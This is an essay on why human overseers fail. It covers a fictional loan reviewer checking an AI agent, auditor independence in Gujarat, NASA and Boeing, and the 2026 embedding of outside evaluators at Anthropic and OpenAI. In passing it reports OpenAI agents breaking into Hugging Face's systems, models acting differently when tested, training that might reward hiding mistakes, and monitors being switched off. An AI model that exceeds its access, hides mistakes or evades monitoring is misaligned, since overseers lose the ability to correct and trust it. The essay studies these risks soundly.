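Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about a different failure. In April 1994, two American fighter jets patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Written orders barred all aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it, but helicopter crews had got used to going in earlier, and they stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The crew of a radar plane was supposed to keep track of everyone, but had come to treat the helicopters as somebody else's responsibility. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft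 ahead of them and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

Snook calls this "practical drift", people's gradual departure from written procedure. Each group had adapted sensibly to its own work, but the adaptations became deadly when one group relied on the others to follow the rules as written.

The lender's procedure requires a person to review every freeze, so the compliance department checks few freezes itself. The engineers who update the agent assume that Ruth would notice if an update went wrong, and Ruth assumes that they test their updates. In the space shuttle program, people knew about the damaged seals and discussed them at length. At the lender, nobody knows everything that is going unchecked, so more discussion within Ruth's team wouldn't help much. She would have to tell the other departments what she has stopped reading.

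### Whose name is on the decision

In month 18, Ruth signs a statement that a person has reviewed every freeze. She signed the same statement last month, and refusing now would mean admitting that the earlier one was wrong.

If the freezes end in a scandal, the investigators will find her signature. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complicated automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisations behind it, even if that human had little control over what happened.

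One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had cut back the reactor's emergency cooling water. But a light on their control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to people who use AI agents. A company can give someone a pause button and call that oversight, although the button is little use to a person who can't tell what the agent has done. Even with complete records, finding out can take a lot of work. In one example they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

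Nyilasy and colleagues found that people readily hold the human responsible when a mixed team makes a mistake, which makes this outcome more likely. The law may be fairer to Ruth than her employer is, since the lender remains responsible for the frozen accounts. But that won't help her much if the lender's internal inquiry blames a careless reviewer and changes nothing else.

Elish's idea doesn't fit Ruth perfectly, though. The operators at Three Mile Island never had a light that showed the valve's true position, whereas Ruth could once stop any freeze and gave up that control herself, in steps her managers welcomed. She is to blame for signing a statement she knew was untrue. Her managers are also to blame, because they could have compared the statement with the system's log and seen that no person had opened most of the freezes.

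### Whether overseeing agents wears away the skill it needs

If the lender discovers the problem and tells Ruth to go back to reading every freeze, she may no longer be good at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. As a system becomes more reliable, its operator gets less of that practice and will be less ready when it fails.

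Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including whether they approve what a system produces. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour fluent, skimmable plans, which are harder to question. The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any developer's agents have changed in this way.

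The best evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28 percent of patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22 percent of patients when they worked without it. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may have contributed to the drop.

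The brain-scan evidence is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. People can be expected to think less about an essay while it is being written for them. Showing lasting harm would require testing them without the help, and only 18 people returned for the session that did this. Mitchell and colleagues also cite personal accounts by people who found it hard to stay engaged. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users were concerned about losing their understanding of the code, but their concern isn't a measure of how much they had lost.

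An older experiment, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), is closer to Ruth's case. People made navigation decisions with the help of an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. People kept track better when they had more control over the decisions. This is a loss of awareness, which people can regain much faster than a skill.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The data on experienced users are somewhat at odds with their argument, since those users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more.

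None of these studies measured people whose job was to check an agent. The endoscopists and essay writers had help with their own tasks. In month 1 Ruth judges 300 freezes a day, more practice than she ever had before the agent arrived, and careful checking might well keep her sharp. By month 12 she judges none of the most common kind. If her skill fades, the likely cause is that she has stopped using it, even though she is still called the reviewer. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore probably too broad.

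Ruth learned to judge freezes before she stopped reading them, but her successor might never learn to. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents from the beginning may never develop the skills they would need to step in. Ruth's successor would take over a job in which most freezes go through unread, and would have to learn to recognize a bad one from colleagues who no longer check for them.

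## Who pays, promotes and can punish the overseer

Omar, Ruth's invented successor, does learn to recognise when the agent has wrongly frozen an account. In his fourth month he finds that it has been freezing the accounts of borrowers who have just changed banks. If he tells the compliance department, the lender will switch the agent off for a month and his colleagues will miss their targets. The manager who would have to explain the missed targets also decides whether to promote Omar.

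Whether an overseer who has seen a fault and judged it correctly then acts on it depends partly on what he would lose by reporting it and who has the power to punish him.

### A model of the silent supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. Tirole's "agent" is a person, so at the lender the term refers to the loan team, not the AI agent. The directors are the principal and Omar is the supervisor.

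The agent's results depend on effort and on conditions that the principal can't see. In good conditions, the agent can reach a normal result with little work. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were good. He can hide this proof but can't forge it. An agent who did little work therefore wants the supervisor to report finding nothing, and will share the gains in return.

The principal can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor more for a report than the agent can offer for silence, but this is expensive when the agent has a lot to lose. The principal can also make the agent's pay depend less on results, so the agent gains less from hiding the truth. On the loan desk, a smaller bonus for clearing the queue would give Omar's colleagues less reason to want him quiet.

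A team can also make a deal with its overseer before there is anything to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop looking. They show that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. But Omar has 96 seconds for each case, and finding out why a borrower's payments stopped takes far longer. Ruth's standing permission had much the same effect as such a deal, although nobody paid her for it.

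### What silence is worth

The model gives a simple condition. A supervisor who has found a fault reports it only if

reward for reporting > value of silence

Omar's colleagues can reward his silence without money by staying friendly and continuing to explain what the agent did, and his manager can promote him. He risks losing all of this if he reports, so it counts towards the value of silence. The figures below are invented.

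| What Omar expects to lose by reporting | Value to him |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' goodwill | $600 |
| Promotion (a 10-point lower chance of a raise worth $8,000) | $800 |
| Access (extra hours in the logs when colleagues stop explaining things) | $600 |
| Value of silence | $2,000 |

If the lender rewards a report with a commendation that Omar values at $300, he stays silent. The lender could raise the reward above $2,000, but that would give reviewers a reason to report faults that don't exist. A reviewer on a loan desk can do this by making an ordinary freeze sound alarming, whereas Tirole's supervisor can't forge proof.

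The lender could instead recheck some of Omar's cases. If there is a 10 percent chance that a recheck exposes his silence, and exposure would cost him $10,000, silence is worth $1,000 less to him. That leaves $1,000, still more than $300. Or the lender could let the compliance department decide his promotion, which lowers the value of silence by $800, to $1,200. Neither change alone is enough to make Omar report, but he does report if the lender makes both, because silence is then worth only $200 to him.

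People don't assign values to their friendships like this, and an honest reviewer may report a fault for no reward at all. Counting conscience as part of the reward would make the condition fit whatever Omar did. The condition is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting what one person will do. It also applies only to a reviewer who knows there is something to report, so it doesn't cover the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues described in auditors.

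### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of changing who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 factories.

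Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories were over the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, while independent engineers who measured the same pollutant at the same places found that 59 percent were. The auditors had put nearly three-quarters of the factories just below the limit, where a reading counts as compliant without looking suspiciously good.

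Under the old system, auditors already needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. False reporting was widespread despite this rotation rule, probably because each new auditor still depended on the factory for the fee and wanted a reputation for leniency among future clients.

The experiment changed four things for the selected factories:

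- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the pool paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

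Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. With the changes, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory in the new system.

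Factories in the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. This modest drop depends partly on a few control factories with very high readings. It shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories seem to have made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

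### Why the bundle hides its active ingredient

Every factory in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would keep winning clients even if a central pool paid the fees. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. In Omar's case, too, two changes work only together.

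Auditors in the new system received a bonus for accuracy only from the second year. The pollution they reported jumped when the bonus began, interrupting a steady decline, which suggests that the bonus helped. But it began at every factory in the new system on the same date, so anything else that changed for those factories then could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that rechecks helped too. Towards the end of the experiment, engineers rechecked some factories still under the old system, and auditors whose clients had just been rechecked became more accurate.

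Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation. An audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra income no matter which factory it was auditing, but it reported more honestly only at factories under the new system.

A lender couldn't copy the experiment exactly, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a freeze was prudent, whereas the engineers could measure smoke a few days after the auditor and get a comparable number. Gujarat's auditors also spent only about three days a year at each factory, and many were apparently making readings up. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about deliberate false reporting but weak evidence about reviewers who have sincerely come to share their team's view. Duflo and colleagues present it partly as a test of whether better incentives can overcome an auditor's ties to a client, but randomly assigning auditors to factories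 also weakened those ties.

### NASA's safety staff and the programme that paid them

The factories in Gujarat hired outside auditors, while the staff who checked the space shuttle's safety worked inside NASA. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Sixteen days later, Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines why NASA's safety staff did not press the issue.

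The shuttle programme bought safety services from the space centres that supported it, so its budget affected how much safety checking it got. The Board wrote that programmes could "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". Cost and schedule pressures could influence safety discussions without anyone intending it.

One manager at NASA's Johnson Space Center held four roles. He represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety, and also advised the programme's manager. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters that required him to assess his own work independently, which accountants would call a self-review threat.

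During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing to see whether the foam had damaged it. Managers refused, and the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown this. Safety staff sat on this team and on the team that managed the flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described them as "largely silent".

This happened 17 years after the Challenger accident, when a presidential commission had told NASA to set up a safety office independent of its programmes. NASA created the office at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff at the centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In 1990 Congress's audit office called for central funding, and most of NASA's safety managers apparently agreed that it would ensure independence,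 but NASA still hadn't adopted it by 2003.

The Board also found that the safety department was understaffed and couldn't carry out detailed analysis of its own. A safety officer who kept quiet in a meeting may have feared for the department's budget, or may have had no analysis to set against the programme's figures. Central funding would remove that fear, but it wouldn't supply the missing analysis unless the budget also grew.

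The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected people inside NASA to resist its changes. When NASA examined the report for agency-wide lessons, it repeated the conclusion that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. Since 2009 Boeing has held an authorisation under which employees on its own payroll, now called unit members, check on the FAA's behalf whether aircraft meet the rules.

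In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A committee of the House of Representatives published these figures in 2020 while investigating two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. The survey doesn't show how often pressure led to a wrong approval, but an employee who fears reporting pressure may also fear reporting a fault.

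Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law gave the FAA a say in choosing unit members and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. It also required a panel of outside experts to review manufacturers that hold such authorisations. The panel's findings on Boeing appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which draws on seven surveys and more than 250 interviews.

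Boeing had by then reorganised the management of the unit. The panel found that this reduced but didn't eliminate opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. Retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings, which affect who is sent home without pay when work is short. Some unit members also doubted that they could use Boeing's safety reporting systems without being punished for it. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety.

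In Tirole's terms, the law raised the penalty for people who apply pressure but left the company in control of much of what a unit member gains by staying silent. A manager can break the law by ordering a unit member to sign, but it is much harder to prove that a small raise or a poor place in the furlough ranking was a punishment.

According to a statement from Senator Cantwell's office about a Senate hearing that April, interference was still occurring, and the FAA had given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan instead of the six months the panel suggested. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

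Stronger evidence of pressure came in September 2025, when the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The alleged violations date from September 2023 to February 2024, while the expert panel was still working. The FAA has nevertheless kept the arrangement. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years and let the company resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

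Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than most outsiders could, which is a good reason to use them as overseers. But the panel found that the company could still punish a unit member for doing the job, despite a law against interference, a reorganised unit and close attention from Congress. A reviewer on a loan desk usually has none of these protections.

### Ethics staff inside technology companies

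Technology companies employ people to find harms, such as discrimination against some users, in their AI products before release. Many can only advise and can't stop a release, so they are not always overseers in the full sense. But they depend on product teams much as Omar depends on the loan team.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work in industry. They found that companies often acted only after bad publicity or outside pressure. Staff often had unclear roles or did this work on top of another job, and their employers rarely counted it when judging their performance. Some hoped they would one day be able to stop a product from launching, which suggests they had little authority at the time.

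In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues describe similar problems among employees who tried to bring ethics into product development. Their companies prioritised product launches, so ethical concerns competed with release dates. The companies also rewarded measurable results, and an employee who prevents a harm has none to show. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships through which ethics staff learned what product teams were building. As a result, employees took a personal risk when they raised a problem, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

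This affects both what staff gain and what they lose by reporting. An employer that can't measure prevented harm will rarely reward it, and staff who need a product team's cooperation to do any work have a lot to lose by annoying that team.

A company can also get rid of the whole team. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. A reorganisation had already cut the team from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it was still committed to the work. The layoffs came while Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, but the report doesn't show that the company meant to punish anyone for objecting.

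In later interviews, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked practitioners what had led companies to give responsible AI more priority. They found varied, conflicting motives and no guaranteed way to achieve this. All of these studies rely on what staff said about their own employers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The studies also describe work on products and models, mostly from before companies used AI agents widely, so they show how dependence arises but not how often it leads a reviewer to approve a bad action.

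### Why standing in the organisation still matters

People who defend embedded oversight reply, with good reason, that an overseer who owes the team nothing may also have no influence over it. If a reviewer comes from another department and knows little about a product team's work, the team can leave the reports unread and has no need to retaliate.

NASA's experience partly supports them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised safety staff for depending on the shuttle programme, but also found that safety engineering was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. The ethics employees whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also needed relationships with product teams, and became less effective when reorganisations cut those ties.

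A veto may not help an overseer who relies on the team for information. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority), which depends on who has the information. Omar may have the right to reject any freeze, but if only his colleagues can explain why the agent proposed it, they largely control the outcome. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem in meetings, where the programme almost always had more information and more capacity to analyse it.

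The right to decide still has value, however. In Aghion and Tirole's model, who has formal authority also affects who has information. An overseer whose decision will count has more reason to study a case and, with enough time and access, may come to understand it independently of the team.

The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force, is some evidence that a checker can be both independent and influential. It has its own engineers and laboratories, and isn't under pressure from the launch schedule or budget. The Board found that 2.9 percent of the launches the corporation helped to verify failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The Board credits the corporation's checks for the difference, but military and commercial launches may also differ in their rockets, budgets and tolerance of risk.

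If an overseer earns standing by being helpful, the team can withdraw it after the first unwelcome report. It is harder to take away standing that comes from expertise, direct access to records and the authority to make decisions that others must respect. So a separate reporting line helps only if the person who receives the overseer's reports will act on them.

Whether Omar reports the fault can depend on how likely he thinks the compliance department is to act. Suppose compliance decides his promotion but nobody rechecks his cases, so silence is worth $1,200 to him. Reporting is worth $300 for the commendation, plus $1,600 if it stops the wrong freezes. If he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that compliance will act, reporting is worth $700 and he keeps quiet. If he thinks the chance is three in four, reporting is worth $1,500 and he reports the fault.

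## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Omar's manager can hold back his promotion. A company can't do that to an outside evaluator, who works for another organisation, but it can stop inviting the evaluator in. This became a practical problem in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### How the evaluators came inside

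Until recently, outside evaluators worked remotely and often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before release. In June 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection and under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

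*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final checkpoint is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, notes that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an evaluator who receives only the model can't see these. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Nuclear inspectors moved from regional offices to the plants for similar reasons.

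The case for embedding outside evaluators grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. At the end of the month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but according to Reuters the document includes nothing on how to carry it out.

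Anthropic compared its planned evaluators with bank examiners. Both work inside the companies they assess, but examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose or remove them the way an AI company can choose or remove its evaluators. If even bank examiners came to depend on bankers' goodwill, evaluators have more reason to. A law could change this. In early December, Amodei published a second essay on what he thinks AI legislation should include, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

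### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic chose its first, Faculty, in September. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and its work will include testing Anthropic's models and assessing whether they behave as intended. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model Claude to large businesses, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. A critical report from Faculty could therefore hurt a product that its parent company helps to sell.

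Nothing suggests that Faculty would soften a report for this reason, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But financial auditors face a stricter rule. American regulations bar an accounting firm from having a direct business relationship with a listed company it audits, however honest the firm is.

Anthropic also works with METR and with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models.

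The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also let OpenAI approve each person Transluce sends and screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want a security check before showing outside evaluators an unreleased model. But if OpenAI rejected a well-known critic on grounds of confidentiality, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

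Payment looks like less of a problem, at least for the nonprofits whose terms are public. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens (units of model use). An evaluator can't buy this access anywhere else, so losing it could hurt more than losing a fee. The Gujarat reform changed who paid the auditors and also stopped factories from choosing them, whereas AI companies still choose their evaluators.

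Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly meant to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Goodfire's staff help repair a training run and later assess the resulting model, they will be checking their own work, as Ruth did.

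### What the evaluators can see

The table compares three agreements. Anthropic's terms come from a Reuters report of 15 October, Apollo's mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Transluce's from its own announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
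| Open to the evaluator | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data and training results relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Closed to the evaluator | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or proprietary | Further material, unless OpenAI agrees to a request |
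| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Redactions, whose effect Apollo can explain | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. METR also has less access at OpenAI than it asked for. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI wrote the footnote.

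Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

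Critics and defenders of these terms partly disagree about what an embedded evaluator is for. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues that embedding works only if evaluators have an employee's access, and that OpenAI is instead hiring them for specific jobs. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a defined task for evaluators, who would try to verify or refute particular safety claims that a company has made. The company would find it harder to dismiss a finding about a definite claim, but whoever writes the claims also decides what goes unexamined. On the loan desk, an evaluator who had agreed to check whether the agent freezes accounts too readily might never learn that it also misquotes interest rates.

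METR's agreement with OpenAI falls between the two. OpenAI chose the training run, which is its largest so far to use reinforcement learning (the phase in which a model learns from rewards). METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access, and it can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI led to a public quarrel in early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complaining that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. According to *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (Infobae, 2026), Chen said the evaluators had access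 to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision while they were still negotiating. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

Breadth of access matters because Apollo has to assess negative claims, such as the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's training has ten stages and one of them rewards it for hiding mistakes. An evaluator who can study only one stage, chosen at random, has a 10 percent chance of picking that one. In the model of seeing, judging and acting, P(seen) then can't rise above 0.1, however skilled and independent the evaluator is. The real odds may be better, because the largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to look first. But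 finding no problem there would be little evidence for the other claims Apollo has to assess, such as that models have never attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.

Evaluators with more access also have more to read. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, the three researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report says the agents had much worse judgement than people, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was overconfident. Six evaluators with access to all of a company's records could therefore still face the loan reviewer's problem of too many cases and too little time.

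### Conversations with employees

Evaluators can't learn from logs which problems the engineers worry about. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and METR proposed in October that AI companies allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI selects the employees who may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Evaluators must also keep a record of formal conversations.

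Apollo can publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions over lunch that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it kept interrupting a training run. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records if its access covers that week. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since the engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a published rumour would be hard to correct. But OpenAI would learn from the request that somebody had talked. If only a few employees knew about the monitor and had permission to speak to Apollo, OpenAI could probably guess who it was.

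### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

Both men link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. In posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she still had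 access to the inbox because she couldn't get the IT department to remove it after she stopped needing it for work. All three believe the official reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI denies this. It says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, one of its research leaders wrote that the company doesn't dismiss employees for raising concerns. The memo also says OpenAI strongly agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' parting letter, which include keeping the September promise to embed outside auditors.

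OpenAI hasn't published the details that would let outsiders decide who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathises with the researchers but accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons to stay silent. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who helps an evaluator may unintentionally break a confidentiality rule, especially if the rule is unclear. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

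Outside evaluators have a problem whichever side of the dispute is right. They risk less by annoying OpenAI than its employees do, but they rely on those employees to tell them where to look. An engineer who has followed the dispute but doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a good reason to tell Apollo as little as possible.

### Who controls what the evaluators publish

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the companies' private talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions,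 and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

A week later Anthropic announced three tiers of evaluator:

- An evaluator in the first tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- An evaluator in the second tier receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them in public.
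- An evaluator in the third tier, so far only METR, has access similar to an employee's and much the same publication rights as in the second.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic says it starts new evaluators in the first tier because they need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. A company could also reasonably want to know whether an evaluator handles secrets well before sharing more with it. But the company under review decides whether the evaluator moves up a tier, probably soon after reading the evaluator's latest findings.

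The evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

The companies reply that an evaluator who works inside will learn things that a rival would pay for. A published account of how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and an evaluator who moves to another company takes that knowledge along. To prevent leaks, the parties have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would weaken oversight, because employees are unlikely to speak freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator confined to one company loses the chance to compare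 it with others.

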